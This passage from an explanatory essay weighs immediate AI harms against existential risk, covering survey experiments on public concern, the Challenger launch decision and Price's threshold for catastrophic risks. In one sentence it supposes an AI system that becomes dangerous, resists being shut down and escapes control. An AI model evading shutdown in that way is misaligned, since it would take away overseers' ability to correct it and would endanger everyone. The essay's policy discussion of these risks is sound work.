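| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
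| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase in concern, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). It is the one result that supports Crawford's view, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, all groups, including those who had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

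This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about whether these concerns compete for limited resources, because people can rate two problems as more serious at once but cannot spend the same money on both. A newspaper that prints five stories about extinction may leave out five about discrimination, in which case its readers do not simply see five extra stories. To test Richards and colleagues' argument, researchers would have to track grants, legislators' time and newspaper space.

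### When a yes or no matters

The two-sided picture is easier to defend than its critics usually admit. If an AI system becomes dangerous and people try to shut it down, they will either succeed or fail, and no outcome in between corresponds to Floridi's boring middle. A system that escaped control would threaten people who worry about hiring software as much as everyone else.

People whose beliefs are a matter of degree may also have to choose between two actions. In January 1986 NASA had to either launch the space shuttle *Challenger* or wait. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price, a philosopher who co-founded CSER, uses the case to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms examine many patients who turn out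 to be healthy because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy person. He suggests the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species.

By that standard, the people journalists call optimists and pessimists are often on the same side. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, which is 12,000 times Price's limit. People who disagree enormously about the size of the risk can still agree on whether it is too high to ignore, which is the question that matters for policy.

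Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If a disaster is bad enough, any probability above zero seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Price answers that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. His rule still does not specify how much to spend on precautions. It would also apply to the slow collapse Kasirzadeh describes, which could happen without anyone losing control of a machine. Price wants researchers to work on immediate and existential risks together.
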